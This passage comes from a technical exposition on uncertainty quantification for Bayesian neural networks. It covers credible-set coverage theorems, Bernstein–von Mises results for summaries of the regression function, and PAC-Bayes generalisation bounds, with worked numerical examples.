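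Few coverage theorems exist for Bayesian neural networks. Kong and Kim expect such results to hold but say that nobody has proved them, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that their intervals have no coverage guarantee.

Franssen and Szabó prove coverage for a simpler procedure. They split the data in two, train a deep network on the first part, and use the outputs of its final hidden layer as basis functions. They then put a prior on their coefficients and update it with the second part to get the posterior. With two inputs, β = 1 and n = 10,000, there are about 100 basis functions, ignoring constants.

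The posterior contracts at the near-minimax rate, and its credible balls have good coverage when enlarged by a logarithmic factor, an enlargement that seemed necessary in simulations. The theorem also assumes that the smoothness is known and the basis functions are nearly orthogonal. The orthogonality condition excludes a network whose final hidden layer has only one unit. Such a network may predict well, but its posterior could vary only one coefficient and would be far too confident.

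*The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* (2023) obtains a related result for a posterior linked to a gradient-based sampler. There too, the credible balls must be enlarged sufficiently before they reliably contain the true function.

### Reliable intervals for two summaries

Intervals for a single number are easier to justify than credible sets for a whole function. In regular models with finitely many parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the posterior becomes approximately normal, centred at an efficient estimate and with that estimate's sampling variance, so credible intervals have the right coverage. The theorem usually fails for whole functions but can hold for summaries of them.

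Wang and Ročková (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning*, derive the large-sample posterior of two summaries of f under a spike-and-slab prior on deep ReLU networks. They modify Polson and Ročková's prior by making the last layer fully connected, with normal weights. The first summary is the average of f over the training inputs. Its posterior is approximately normal, centred at the average response with standard deviation 1/√n. At n = 10,000, the 95% interval is the average response plus or minus 0.02. An analyst could compute the same interval without a network, so the theorem mainly shows that the network does not distort it.

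The proof shifts every function in the posterior by a small constant, of order 1/√n. Adjusting the output layer's bias produces exactly this shift and barely changes the bias's prior density. The proof requires of f0 only that it stays within a known bound and has smoothness β below the number of inputs d.

The second summary is the mean square of f over the training inputs. Its posterior standard deviation is approximately 2‖f0‖ₙ/√n, or 0.02 if n = 10,000 and the mean square of f0 is 1. Here the network does help, because the simpler estimate, the average squared response minus the noise variance, has a standard deviation of 0.024. The result requires the smoothness β to lie between d/2 and d. The lower limit keeps the squared contraction rate below 1/√n, so that the error in estimating the whole function does not dominate the width of the interval. With ten input variables, β must be between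 5 and 10, which is a strong requirement.

Both results also hold when β is unknown and the network's width and sparsity have priors. They do not cover the value of f at a particular input, which a prediction interval would need. For averages that weight inputs unequally, Wang and Ročková state a sufficient condition but do not verify it for sparse networks.

### Bounds without a true function

PAC-Bayes bounds give a guarantee at a fixed sample size, without assuming a true function or a noise model. They require independent data, a loss between 0 and 1 and a prior p chosen independently of the data. David McAllester introduced them in the late 1990s. In a common form, which includes a later refinement by Andreas Maurer, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution q over the weights at once:

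average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(q‖p) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

Both averages are over networks drawn from q. Since q can be any distribution, the bound also applies to poor approximations of the posterior. One can also choose q by minimising such a bound, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes how this produces distributions resembling posteriors without Bayes' rule.

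The penalty depends on how far q is from the prior, not directly on the number of weights. For example, suppose a network has 109,851 weights and n = 10,000, p is normal around the starting weights, and q is normal around the trained weights with the same standard deviation σ. If training moves each weight by 0.1σ, the divergence is 549 and the penalty, for δ = 0.05, is 0.17. The bound is informative even though the network has eleven weights per data point. If each weight moves by σ, the divergence is 54,926, the penalty is 1.66 and the bound is useless.

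The divergence also depends on the network's parameterisation. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged but alters the divergence. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) studies whether this freedom can tighten the bounds.

Researchers have computed informative bounds for real networks, some at the scale of ImageNet. But according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), even the best are much weaker than estimates from held-out data. In the example above, 2,000 held-out examples would put the test error within 0.03 of the error observed on them, with the same confidence.

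PAC-Bayes bounds and contraction theorems both depend on how much probability the prior p puts near f0. Let q be the prior restricted to functions within εₙ of f0. Its KL divergence from p is minus the log of the prior probability of those functions, which the prior mass condition limits to C n εₙ². The PAC-Bayes penalty is then about εₙ √(C/2). For C = 1 and εₙ = 0.1, that is 0.07, whereas contraction at this rate suggests an excess squared error of order 0.01. Other versions of the bound avoid the square root but introduce extra factors.

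A PAC-Bayes bound is never lower than the training error, so it cannot show that a network is close to the best possible predictor. A contraction theorem can show this, but only in the limit of infinite data and only if the model's assumptions hold.
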